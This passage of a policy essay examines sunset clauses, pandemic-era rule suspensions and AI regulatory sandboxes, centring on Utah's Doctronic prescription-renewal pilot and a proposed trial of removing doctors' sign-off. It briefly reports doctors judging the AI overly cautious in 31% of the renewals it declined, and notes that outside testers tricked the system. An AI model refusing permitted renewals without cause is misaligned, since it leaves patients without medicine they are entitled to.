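According to Gersen, enthusiasm faded quickly because agencies had to prepare for the reviews, legislative committees had to conduct them, and the benefits seemed small or uncertain. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Research on Tennessee found that legislators there did review agencies more often, though this is a modest success if the reviews change little.

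A 2025 statistical study by Ryan Quandt and T. Jones is more favorable. Quandt, chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, summarizes it in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. He and Jones found the most consistent gains in states whose sunset laws apply to whole agencies. Laws that apply to individual rules could also help, but only if legislators examined the rules seriously and any rule they didn't vote to keep lapsed. Otherwise the expiry dates became "symbolic deadlines".

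These results are correlations, and the gains varied a lot between states. A legislature willing to carry out its threat to close an agency may also govern better in other ways, which would make its sunset law look more effective than it was. Even so, the study and Calabresi's complaint both imply that an expiry date does little if renewal is a habit.

### Eighteen thousand regulations with expiry dates

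On January 19, 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, HHS finalized a rule that would have put expiry dates on about 18,000 of its own regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Fading into the sunset* (2022). Federal law already required agencies to review certain rules that affect small businesses, and HHS wanted to make sure the reviews took place. Any regulation the department did not assess in time would expire.

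The Department of Health and Human Services' *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) describes how the withdrawn "sunset rule" would have set expiry dates. Each regulation would have expired on the latest of three dates: five years after the sunset rule took effect, ten years after the regulation was adopted, or ten years after its last review. The secretary could have extended a regulation once, for up to a year, if the public interest required it.

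If all 18,000 had come due in the first five years, the department would have had to review about 14 every working day. Newer regulations had more time, so the actual pace would have been slower, but staff would still have had to choose between reviewing old rules and doing their other work. A regulation could therefore have expired because the department was too busy to review it, whether or not the regulation was protecting anyone.

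HHS completed the process in less than three months. It sent the final version to the White House before the comment period on the Medicare regulations closed. HHS received more than 500 comments, almost all hostile. Two of the few supportive comments came from a person who had drafted the rule's economic analysis under an agreement with the department.

Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. HHS, by then under the Biden administration, postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022 before it took effect. The department now believed the expiry provision was unlawful because it would have scheduled the end of thousands of regulations without considering what each one did for public health. It estimated that withdrawing the rule would save $70 million to $76 million a year in staff time and public comments.

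That estimate leaves out any benefit from finding and repealing bad regulations. The department also acknowledged that its new leaders had different priorities. Since the rule never operated, nobody knows how many regulations would have lapsed by accident. But its critics had identified a serious flaw in the design: a safeguard would have lapsed if the department simply failed to review it.

### Expiring energy rules

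President Trump returned to the idea on April 9, 2025, when he ordered FERC, the federal energy regulator, and nine other agencies to add expiry dates to their energy regulations. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) explains that each regulation would lapse on its date unless the agency first asked for comments on the regulation's costs and benefits and then decided to extend it.

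The White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* required agencies to have their expiry rules in effect by September 30, 2025. FERC issued its rule a day late, and the Energy Department took until May 2026.

FERC listed 53 regulations to sunset, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* reports that most were administrative, such as a requirement to file notices on floppy disks. FERC dropped one provision after an objection and set the others to expire on December 5, 2026, one year after its rule took effect. Removing them would be harmless tidying, much like the trivial repeals Calabresi described, and would provide little evidence of how well sunset clauses work on rules that matter.

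The Energy Department's list was more contentious. It covered 21 parts of the federal code, including protections for contractors' employees, procedures for research misconduct and penalties for mishandling classified information. The department expected little controversy and planned for the rule setting the expiry dates to take effect on July 13, 2026. Critics objected that the department had barely explained why these regulations should end, and that the regulations would expire even if it never held the promised comment period. The department withdrew the rule on July 9, but an identical proposal is still pending.

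### Who reviewed the suspensions of 2020

The main federal review clause for the suspensions was in President Trump's executive order of May 19, 2020. It required agencies to determine which of their temporary measures would promote economic recovery if made permanent. An agency could do this without asking whether the suspended safeguards had been preventing harm.

That November, HHS asked for public comments on its own measures and also proposed to make its regulations expire. On February 24, 2021, the new president, Joe Biden, revoked the May order, which ended the review before agencies could have learned much about harms that develop slowly, such as addiction.

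In its October 2021 survey, GAO also asked agencies whether they had assessed any of their suspensions or other temporary changes. *Agencies Increased Use of Some Regulatory Flexibilities* (2022) reports the furthest stage each agency had reached in assessing any of them.

| Furthest progress on any assessment | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Completed one and used it in a decision | 10 |
| Completed one but had not used it | 5 |
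| Assessment under way | 5 |
| Assessment planned | 1 |
| No plans | 2 |

The remaining agency, NASA, had made no such changes. Fifteen of the 24 agencies completed an assessment, but an agency counted if it had studied one change out of dozens, and the evidence could be entirely qualitative. The EPA, for example, found that holding community meetings online had raised attendance and cut costs, although some people lacked internet access. This finding doesn't show whether the agency's pollution monitoring had been preventing harm.

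GAO interviewed officials at five agencies about particular changes, and four of the agencies had left at least one change unassessed. Several officials said they were still busy responding to the pandemic. Some also saw no point in assessing a change they did not plan to keep. For example, the Small Business Administration had let owners who were behind on student loans apply for emergency business loans, and it did not intend to study the results because it had meant the change to be temporary.

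Together, these reasons rule out a review at any time. Officials are too busy during the emergency, and the evidence is incomplete. Afterward, the suspension is over and officials have moved on, even though researchers can learn the most from a suspension that has ended.

A written plan did not guarantee a review. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had a pandemic plan that called for monitoring temporary changes and evaluating them after the emergency. GAO found that CMS had done little to oversee its changes to home care under Medicaid. CMS agreed to evaluate those changes but had not finished by December 2021. The White House budget office, which could have coordinated the agencies, told GAO that it had not yet worked with them systematically on a review because the pandemic was continuing.

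### Why some suspensions became permanent

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* argues that whether a rule came back depended largely on the legal form of its suspension. If officials had tied the suspension to an emergency declaration, the old rule returned automatically when the emergency ended. For example, airline passengers lost their allowance for 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitizer on May 11, 2023. There is no comprehensive count of how many rules returned.

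The institute contrasts this with takeaway alcohol. States had let restaurants sell cocktails to go, often with expiry dates well after the emergency. Colorado's permission was due to expire in 2025, but the state made it permanent in May 2024. By mid-2024, 29 states and Washington, DC, had permanently legalized cocktails to go.

The later dates probably helped, but so did organized supporters. Restaurants made good money from the drinks, and customers enjoyed them. Pennsylvania's suspension ended in 2021, but restaurants and alcohol manufacturers still won a new law three years later. The institute's evidence of success is public satisfaction, which doesn't show whether the change led to more drunk driving or underage drinking.

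People also get used to a suspension. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, describe temporary law as a kind of nudge that steers people's behavior without permanently restricting their choices. *After the sunset* finds that temporary laws can go on affecting behavior after they expire. Similarly, millions of patients and their doctors built routines around the telehealth waivers and then objected to losing them. Hardly any solicitors in England had used video witnessing for wills, so few people complained when it ended.

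Whether a suspension lasted also depended on whether an agency could write a permanent rule in time. SAMHSA finished its methadone rule about three months before the temporary exemption would have expired. No single agency controlled the licensing waivers, and each state had to act separately for patients who were few and scattered. Evidence had some influence, most clearly in the FDA's decisions on mifepristone and antibody tests, but a suspension could continue without good evidence of safety or lapse without any evidence of harm.

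The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposes that a suspended federal rule stay suspended until the agency has analyzed its costs and benefits and asked for public comments, and Congress has had 60 legislative days to block its return. Officials would need no such process to suspend a rule. The proposal would stop agencies from restoring rules without thinking about them, which is a failing of the current system.

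However, public comment usually takes months, and the safeguard would stay suspended during that time. Under the institute's procedure, companies could have gone on selling unreviewed antibody tests for months while the FDA collected comments on whether to review them. Officials who knew that a suspension would be hard to end might also refuse to grant one in the next emergency.

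## Suspension and review clauses for AI rules

Governments now use expiry dates and required reviews for AI too. Some have postponed new AI rules, and others have relaxed existing rules for particular AI companies. Many of these exemptions are part of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which selected firms test a product for a limited time, sometimes with some rules relaxed.

### Delays, sandboxes and waivers

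The European Union's AI Act places duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that and postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

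The delay postponed duties that had never applied, so researchers have no earlier period of operation to compare with it. They could compare the months before and after December 2027, but someone would have to start recording harm from hiring and lending software well before then. The delay also leaves less evidence for the Act's main review. Under the original text, the European Commission must report on the whole law by August 2029. By then, the first high-risk duties will have applied for 20 months instead of the three years originally planned.

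The Act also provides for sandboxes in EU countries, but they suspend little of the law. A firm develops its system under a regulator's guidance, and if the firm follows the agreed plan in good faith, the regulator will not fine it for breaking the Act. The firm still has to pay for any harm it causes.

American sandboxes go further, because officials can set a rule aside.

| Program | What officials can relax | For how long | What firms report | At expiry |
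|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Named state rules, for one company and one use | 12 months, plus up to two 12-month extensions | Set by each agreement; usually monthly data, complaints and known harm | State rules apply again |
| Texas | State rules that would block an approved test | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | Quarterly data on performance, risks and user feedback | State rules apply again |
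| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal rules | Two years at a time, up to ten | Harm to consumers within 72 hours, and regular reports | Federal rules apply again |

Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May, sets Utah's current terms. The state's AI office must audit each company regularly, can end an agreement at any time, and reports to lawmakers every November. Texas created its sandbox in a law that took effect in January 2026. Texas officials can't waive that law's bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

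The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Companies could treat a waiver that long as permanent, a risk Gersen warned about with long sunset periods. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO in December 2025. It uses enforcement discretion to let selected makers of digital health devices supply certain Medicare patients before the agency has authorized the devices. In return, the makers collect and report data on how patients fare, which they can later use to apply for authorization and so bring the devices back under the ordinary rule. But the Medicare payment program behind the pilot is due to run for ten years, so the FDA would need to set earlier deadlines for individual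 devices to keep the exemption short.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The most informative American test so far is Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health AI company. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions a human clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the bottle. The software checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs contains no controlled substances.

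Legally, this is enforcement discretion. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against the doctor named on the prescriptions, as long as the company follows the contract. Patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies.

The agreement removes the human check in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The contract listed measures, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no passing scores. The state has since tightened the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now approve the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs in advance. The state has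 also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate 97% of the time. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, of which the first doctor would hold back about 65 and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval.

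The 97% is generous, because only the renewals that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. A second doctor might also have questioned some that the first approved. The state now requires at least 95% agreement in its pilots for new treatments. Doctronic would fail that test if only the first doctor's verdict counted, but pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions didn't cover. Doctors also thought the software had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

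About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor was still approving every prescription renewal at that point, and also seven months into the program, so the lack of reported incidents shows little about what would happen without a doctor's approval.

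In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (quoted in TechTarget), for example to adjust a dose or spot a new drug interaction. The state kept the pilot going but set up a working group with the board. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would let the AI check the patient's answers against it.

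Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for it to continue. By then Utah was expanding the experiment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels until October 5, 2027. Doctors must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe alone and doctors will review its decisions daily. The state also approved AI prescription renewals by August AI, and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that outside evaluators will take part, which should help with the problem of companies evaluating themselves.

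### The case for testing AI policy

In *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, Perault and Brennen argue that regulators often write technology rules as if they already knew the results, and that governments should run trials instead. Besides sandboxes, they propose "policy experiments", which test a new rule, such as a certification program for checking users' ages online, on existing products. They also propose a hybrid that tests a new product and a new rule together.

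Their model law for a sandbox on online violence includes several provisions that the 2020 suspensions lacked. Each test lasts 12 months, users learn that the product is experimental, and an 11-member committee reports to the legislature every year. The program expires after four years unless lawmakers extend it for a finite period.

The model law also has weaknesses. It would shield companies from state privacy and data breach laws during the test, so the committee could lose the breach reports it needs, as OCR did with video visits. A company could also put its warning to users in the terms of service, which hardly anyone reads.

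In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an essay for the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, Frazier calls for expiry dates on AI rules themselves. His example is a rule requiring truckers to put warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck. A driverless truck might need to carry a person just to do that. An expiry date would force a decision about the rule, but a trial would lead to a better decision. Researchers could compare collisions with stopped trucks that used triangles to collisions with those that used flashing lights.

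Frazier acknowledges that lawmakers may promise a review to win votes and then let a temporary law become permanent. Companies may also hesitate to spend money complying with a law that could soon expire. He recommends setting the criteria for renewal in advance and asking university AI law centers to do the evaluations. He also supports sunrise clauses, but in his version a law takes effect only once the regulator shows it can enforce the law. The EU had a similar reason for its delay, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

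Frazier argues that rules need reviewing, citing a study in which 22 federal agencies revised, clarified or removed regulatory text in 90% of their reviews. The share of rules that had failed may be lower, because agencies may have reviewed the rules they already wanted to change, and clarifying a sentence is a small correction.

There is also a good economic reason to find out which medical rules matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) observes that AI agents can already build whole software projects, partly because software development is lightly regulated. Advances in AI will do less for the economy if heavily regulated fields such as medicine can't use them, though this doesn't show that any particular rule is useless.

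### Legal objections to sandboxes

A state can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's product might be a medical device that needs FDA review, regardless of what Utah has agreed to. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends on two suspensions, one in a published contract with an end date and another that the FDA could withdraw at any time.

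Sandboxes also treat competitors unequally. Each of Utah's agreements covers one named company, so a rival with an equally safe product breaks the law by doing the same thing without an agreement. This inequality is easier to defend during a short test open to other applicants than during a ten-year waiver.

Another objection is that the legislature passed the licensing statutes that protect Utah's patients, but two officials can now agree not to enforce parts of them against a company. The state answers that the head of the agency responsible for a rule must sign the agreement, and that only the legislature or the agency can change the rule permanently. But the medical board's complaint shows that officials can meet those conditions without consulting the people who know the most about the risk. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged it to press for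 strong safeguards.

### A trial of doctors' sign-off

Suppose several states want to know whether a doctor needs to approve AI prescription renewals before they reach the pharmacy. The numbers in this example are invented, except for Utah's.

The states should suspend only the doctor's approval. Identity proofing, the database check and the ban on controlled drugs would stay, and pharmacists could still refer a renewal to a doctor. The trial would then measure only the effect of removing the doctor's approval while the other safeguards remain, so a finding of no added harm would not justify dropping the pharmacist's role next.

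To make the comparison fair, the states would randomly assign patients to one of two groups when they enroll. Both groups would use the same software, but in one a doctor would approve each renewal before it went out, and in the other the AI would send it directly. Patients would stay in the same group for the whole trial because harm may build up over several renewals. Every prescription would carry the same notice that a doctor may or may not have reviewed it. If pharmacists knew which prescriptions had no review, they might check those more carefully and hide the effect of removing the doctor's approval.

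Utah also staggers the change by moving each drug group ahead after 250 prescriptions, but this doesn't allow a fair comparison. Drugs that doctors seldom argue about will probably advance first, and they may be safer anyway.

The trial would expand in stages to limit how many people face an unknown risk. It might enroll 2,000 patients in one state, then 10,000 in three, then 50,600 across all of them. Each later stage would begin only after an evaluator had checked 90 days of results from the previous one.

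The states would publish the trial's outcome measures before anyone enrolls. The main one could be a death, hospital admission or emergency visit within 90 days that a panel of doctors attributes to the renewed drug. The panel would not know which group the patient was in. The trial should also count days without medicine, because speed is part of the case for removing the doctor. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. But patients already get the round-the-clock AI service with a doctor's approval, so the only benefit of suspending sign-off is the extra time it saves.

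### How many patients a rare harm requires

Assume that 2 in every 1,000 patients suffer a serious harm when doctors sign off. The states decide that one extra case per 1,000 would be too many. To drop the safeguard, they therefore need a 95% confidence interval that excludes an increase that large. If sign-off really makes no difference, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing it is about:

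n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the rate of harm (0.002) and d is the smallest increase that matters (0.001). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen levels of confidence and certainty. The result is about 31,300 patients per group, or 62,600 in all. If the states were willing to risk two extra cases per 1,000, they would need only a quarter as many patients.

Utah's plan is much smaller. Its second phase covers 1,000 patients, and even if none of them came to serious harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which is above the assumed rate with sign-off. Because agreement is common, a phase that small can show whether doctors usually agree with the AI, but it can't show whether removing the doctor raises a rare harm by half. Utah alone might struggle to find 62,600 volunteers in a year, so several states would need to run the same trial.

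### Reports, stopping and expiry

Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who collapses at home and goes to an emergency room may never tell the company. In the trial, patients would agree at enrollment to let hospitals and insurers send their records directly to the evaluator.

The company would still have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, as Utah requires in its newer pilots, or face penalties. It would also have to log every decision and the software version that made it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires similar logs, but it excuses the company from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A trial should keep that duty in force, since the patient's next doctor may need to know what the AI was told.

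The states also need a threshold for stopping the trial. At the invented rate, about two serious harms would be normal among the first 1,000 patients without sign-off. Suppose the trial stops at seven. If removing the doctor makes no difference, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 0.5%. If it makes renewals five times as dangerous, the trial has an 87% chance of stopping at this stage. If it doubles the danger, that chance is only 11%, so the early threshold protects patients mainly against large increases in danger. The trial would also pause for doctors to investigate any death that seemed to result from a renewal.

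An independent evaluator would assign the patients, receive the hospital records and publish the results whatever they were. The states would pay the evaluator from a common fund. Companies would contribute to the fund but would not choose the evaluator.

Utah's office must decide whether to extend an agreement before it expires, but Doctronic's final report is due up to 30 days after the end date. The office gets monthly reports in the meantime, but it could still approve another year before seeing the final report on the first. In the trial, the evaluator would report three months before expiry, and the states would apply a test they had published at the start.

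| Confidence interval for extra harms per 1,000 patients | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|
| Upper end is below 1 | States may drop sign-off permanently for the drugs in the trial |
| Upper end is 1 or more, and lower end is above 0 | Sign-off returns |
| Upper end is 1 or more, and lower end is 0 or below | Sign-off returns unless the states grant one extension to enroll more patients |

If the states do nothing, the sign-off requirement returns. This default works here because the AI service would continue, only somewhat more slowly for patients. Limiting enrollment to 62,600 would also keep millions of patients from coming to rely on the suspension, as they did on the DEA's.

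### Harms too serious to test

Nobody should suspend a safeguard against disaster just to see what happens. If a rule stops people from using AI to make a biological weapon, a single failure could kill more people than the suspension could help. Years without an attack would also be weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 years of trouble-free operation, added up across all the systems in use, to show that the yearly risk per system is below 1 in 10,000.

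Utah applies a version of this principle. Its AI office is less willing to test something when the possible harm is larger and harder to undo, and it keeps emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots. This is sensible, but it means sandboxes will mostly produce evidence about the least important rules. A successful trial of acne prescriptions, for example, should not make anyone more confident about waiving safety tests for the most powerful AI models.

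Regulators can learn about dangerous failures without suspending the safeguard. For prescription renewals, they could submit records for invented patients whose answers hide a known hazard, such as two drugs that are dangerous together, and count how many the AI and the doctors each caught. No real patient would be at risk, and the regulators would know the right answers in advance, as government scientists did when they checked antibody tests against stored blood. This test can expose a weak safeguard, but it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include.

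### Volunteers on their best behavior

Companies that apply to a sandbox expect regulators to look closely at them, so Done Global would have been unlikely to apply. Patients who sign up for AI renewals may also be healthier, or more comfortable with technology, than those who don't. Randomly assigning patients makes the two groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not necessarily representative of other patients.

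The best reply is to limit the permanent rule to what the trial covered. If few patients over 80 enrolled, doctors should keep approving renewals for that age group. New companies would have to pass the test with invented patients before using the relaxed rule, and would then go through a period of full review.

A company may also behave well only while someone is watching. Doctronic has a strong reason to be careful while its contract is up for renewal, but competitors could later push it to cut costs or approve more requests. Regulators can reduce this problem by continuing to collect hospital records after the trial and by checking unannounced. They can't remove it, because a company that expects random checks may still behave differently from one that expects none.

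Doctors who approve hundreds of AI renewals a week and rarely find an error may also start to click through them. If the trial then found that sign-off prevented nothing, the states could conclude only that rushed sign-off was useless, and careful review might still be worth having. The evaluator should record how long doctors spend on each case and slip some invented patients into their queue.

### Models that change during the test

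An AI product can change a great deal between reviews. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow about tenfold during a 12-month agreement and about a thousandfold during the three years that Utah and Texas allow.

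These figures don't measure how well an AI renews prescriptions, and a better model may well be safer. But a trial of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors found many of its refusals overly cautious. The 97% figure describes the system before any such tuning, and a version that approves more borderline cases might get more of them wrong.

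The states could forbid updates during the trial, but patients would be stuck with known errors, and the final results would apply to a product no longer sold. If the states restarted the trial with every update, it would never finish. It would be better to let the company update its software when the new version passes the test with invented patients, and to analyze harm both for each version and for the whole trial.

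Certain events, as well as set dates, would then need to trigger reviews. A new underlying model, a longer list of drugs, twice as many patients or a fall in doctors' agreement below 95% would each start a review within days. Doctors would again approve the affected renewals in advance until the evaluator finished the review. Utah already has a similar trigger in its pilots for new treatments, where the company must return to full human review after a severe incident.

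The company should not be the only one able to trigger a review, because it would have a reason to describe a major change as minor. The evaluator could rerun the test with invented patients every week and look for unexplained changes in the answers. The fixed review date would still be useful as a backstop, because a service could keep the same model and have no reported incidents, and so never trigger a review, while harming patients who did not realize that the renewal was to blame.
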